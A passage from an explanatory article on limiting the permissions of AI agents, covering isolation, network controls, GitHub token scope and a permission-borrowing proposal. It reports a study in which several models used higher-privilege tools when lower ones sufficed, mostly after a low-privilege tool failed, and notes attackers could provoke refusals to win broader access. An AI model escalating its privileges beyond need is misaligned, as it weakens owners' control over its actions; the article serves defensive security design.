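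Restricting one credential doesn't help if the agent can find a broader one, so another approach is to isolate the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolation to limit the damage a failing agent can do, and recommends preventing agents from writing to their own logs. Silverlock proposes checking tool calls in the software that runs the agent and also blocking unapproved connections at the network. If an attacker finds a bug in one of these controls, the other may still work. But a network control can often check only a request's destination. It may not distinguish reading a ticket from deleting one over an approved connection, so the credential still needs its own limits.

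### The cost of narrower permissions

Narrower permissions can prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues show this with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. One common type of broad token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs just two tools, both read-only. A token limited to that task would be safer, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then to work in another repository. Each time, the assistant would have to either fail or ask for more permissions.

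Rules that ignore the purpose of an action have a similar drawback. Siu and colleagues point out that blocking every instruction to delete a file prevents an attacker from destroying data but also stops the user from cleaning up old files. Silverlock expects his own restrictions to refuse some harmless actions, especially when a company has classified its data only roughly. He proposes using those refusals as evidence when reviewing permissions for future tasks, but warns that repeated refusals don't by themselves justify more access, because an attacker could cause them deliberately.

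An alternative to restricting an agent's permissions is to grant broad ones and rely on the agent to use only what it needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. They created 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, all of them sufficient for the task. They counted how often a model used a high-privilege tool while an untried low-privilege one was still available.

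Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small model Qwen3-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Newer models have replaced several of these, so the rates may be out of date. The large differences between models still suggest that a company should test the model it uses before relying on its restraint.

The experiment also simulated temporary faults, such as connection errors, in the low-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only five tasks. It switched to one in 13 tasks after trying a single low-privilege tool, and in 35 tasks after trying two. About nine-tenths of its unnecessary uses of high privilege came after a low-privilege tool had failed. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little in these conditions, but additional training reduced the problem substantially.

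Yang and colleagues tested faults unrelated to permissions, so the result doesn't show how agents respond when a service refuses a request. It is still a reason to remove unneeded permissions instead of relying on the agent not to use them. It also suggests that a developer who narrows one tool should check what the agent does after a refusal, particularly if a broader tool is available.

The borrowing scheme from Parkinson and colleagues is meant to make narrow permissions less burdensome. An agent starts with a small set and can borrow more, within limits set by its owner, without asking a person each time. Each permission has a weight, and in their sample weights reading is 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The agent sees these weights while planning, so it can choose a tool that needs lower-weight permissions or return a permission early. If it repeatedly needs the same extra permission,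 the system suggests that the owner add it to the starting set.

No one has yet shown that this works. Parkinson and colleagues present it as a research proposal and leave open how well it would perform in practice. A language model doesn't conserve its budget by default, so developers would have to make using less of it part of the model's goal and have a separate system enforce the limits.

Direct measurements of how much narrower permissions hinder work are hard to find. The 93% approval figure doesn't show how many requests people received or how many tasks failed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate these restrictions, and recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, the burden on users and added delay as well as prevented attacks. The tracker's developers could start by checking their own logs for edits that Chloe's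 agent was refused and that she then made on the web page. If there are many, the agent's limits are probably too narrow for her work.
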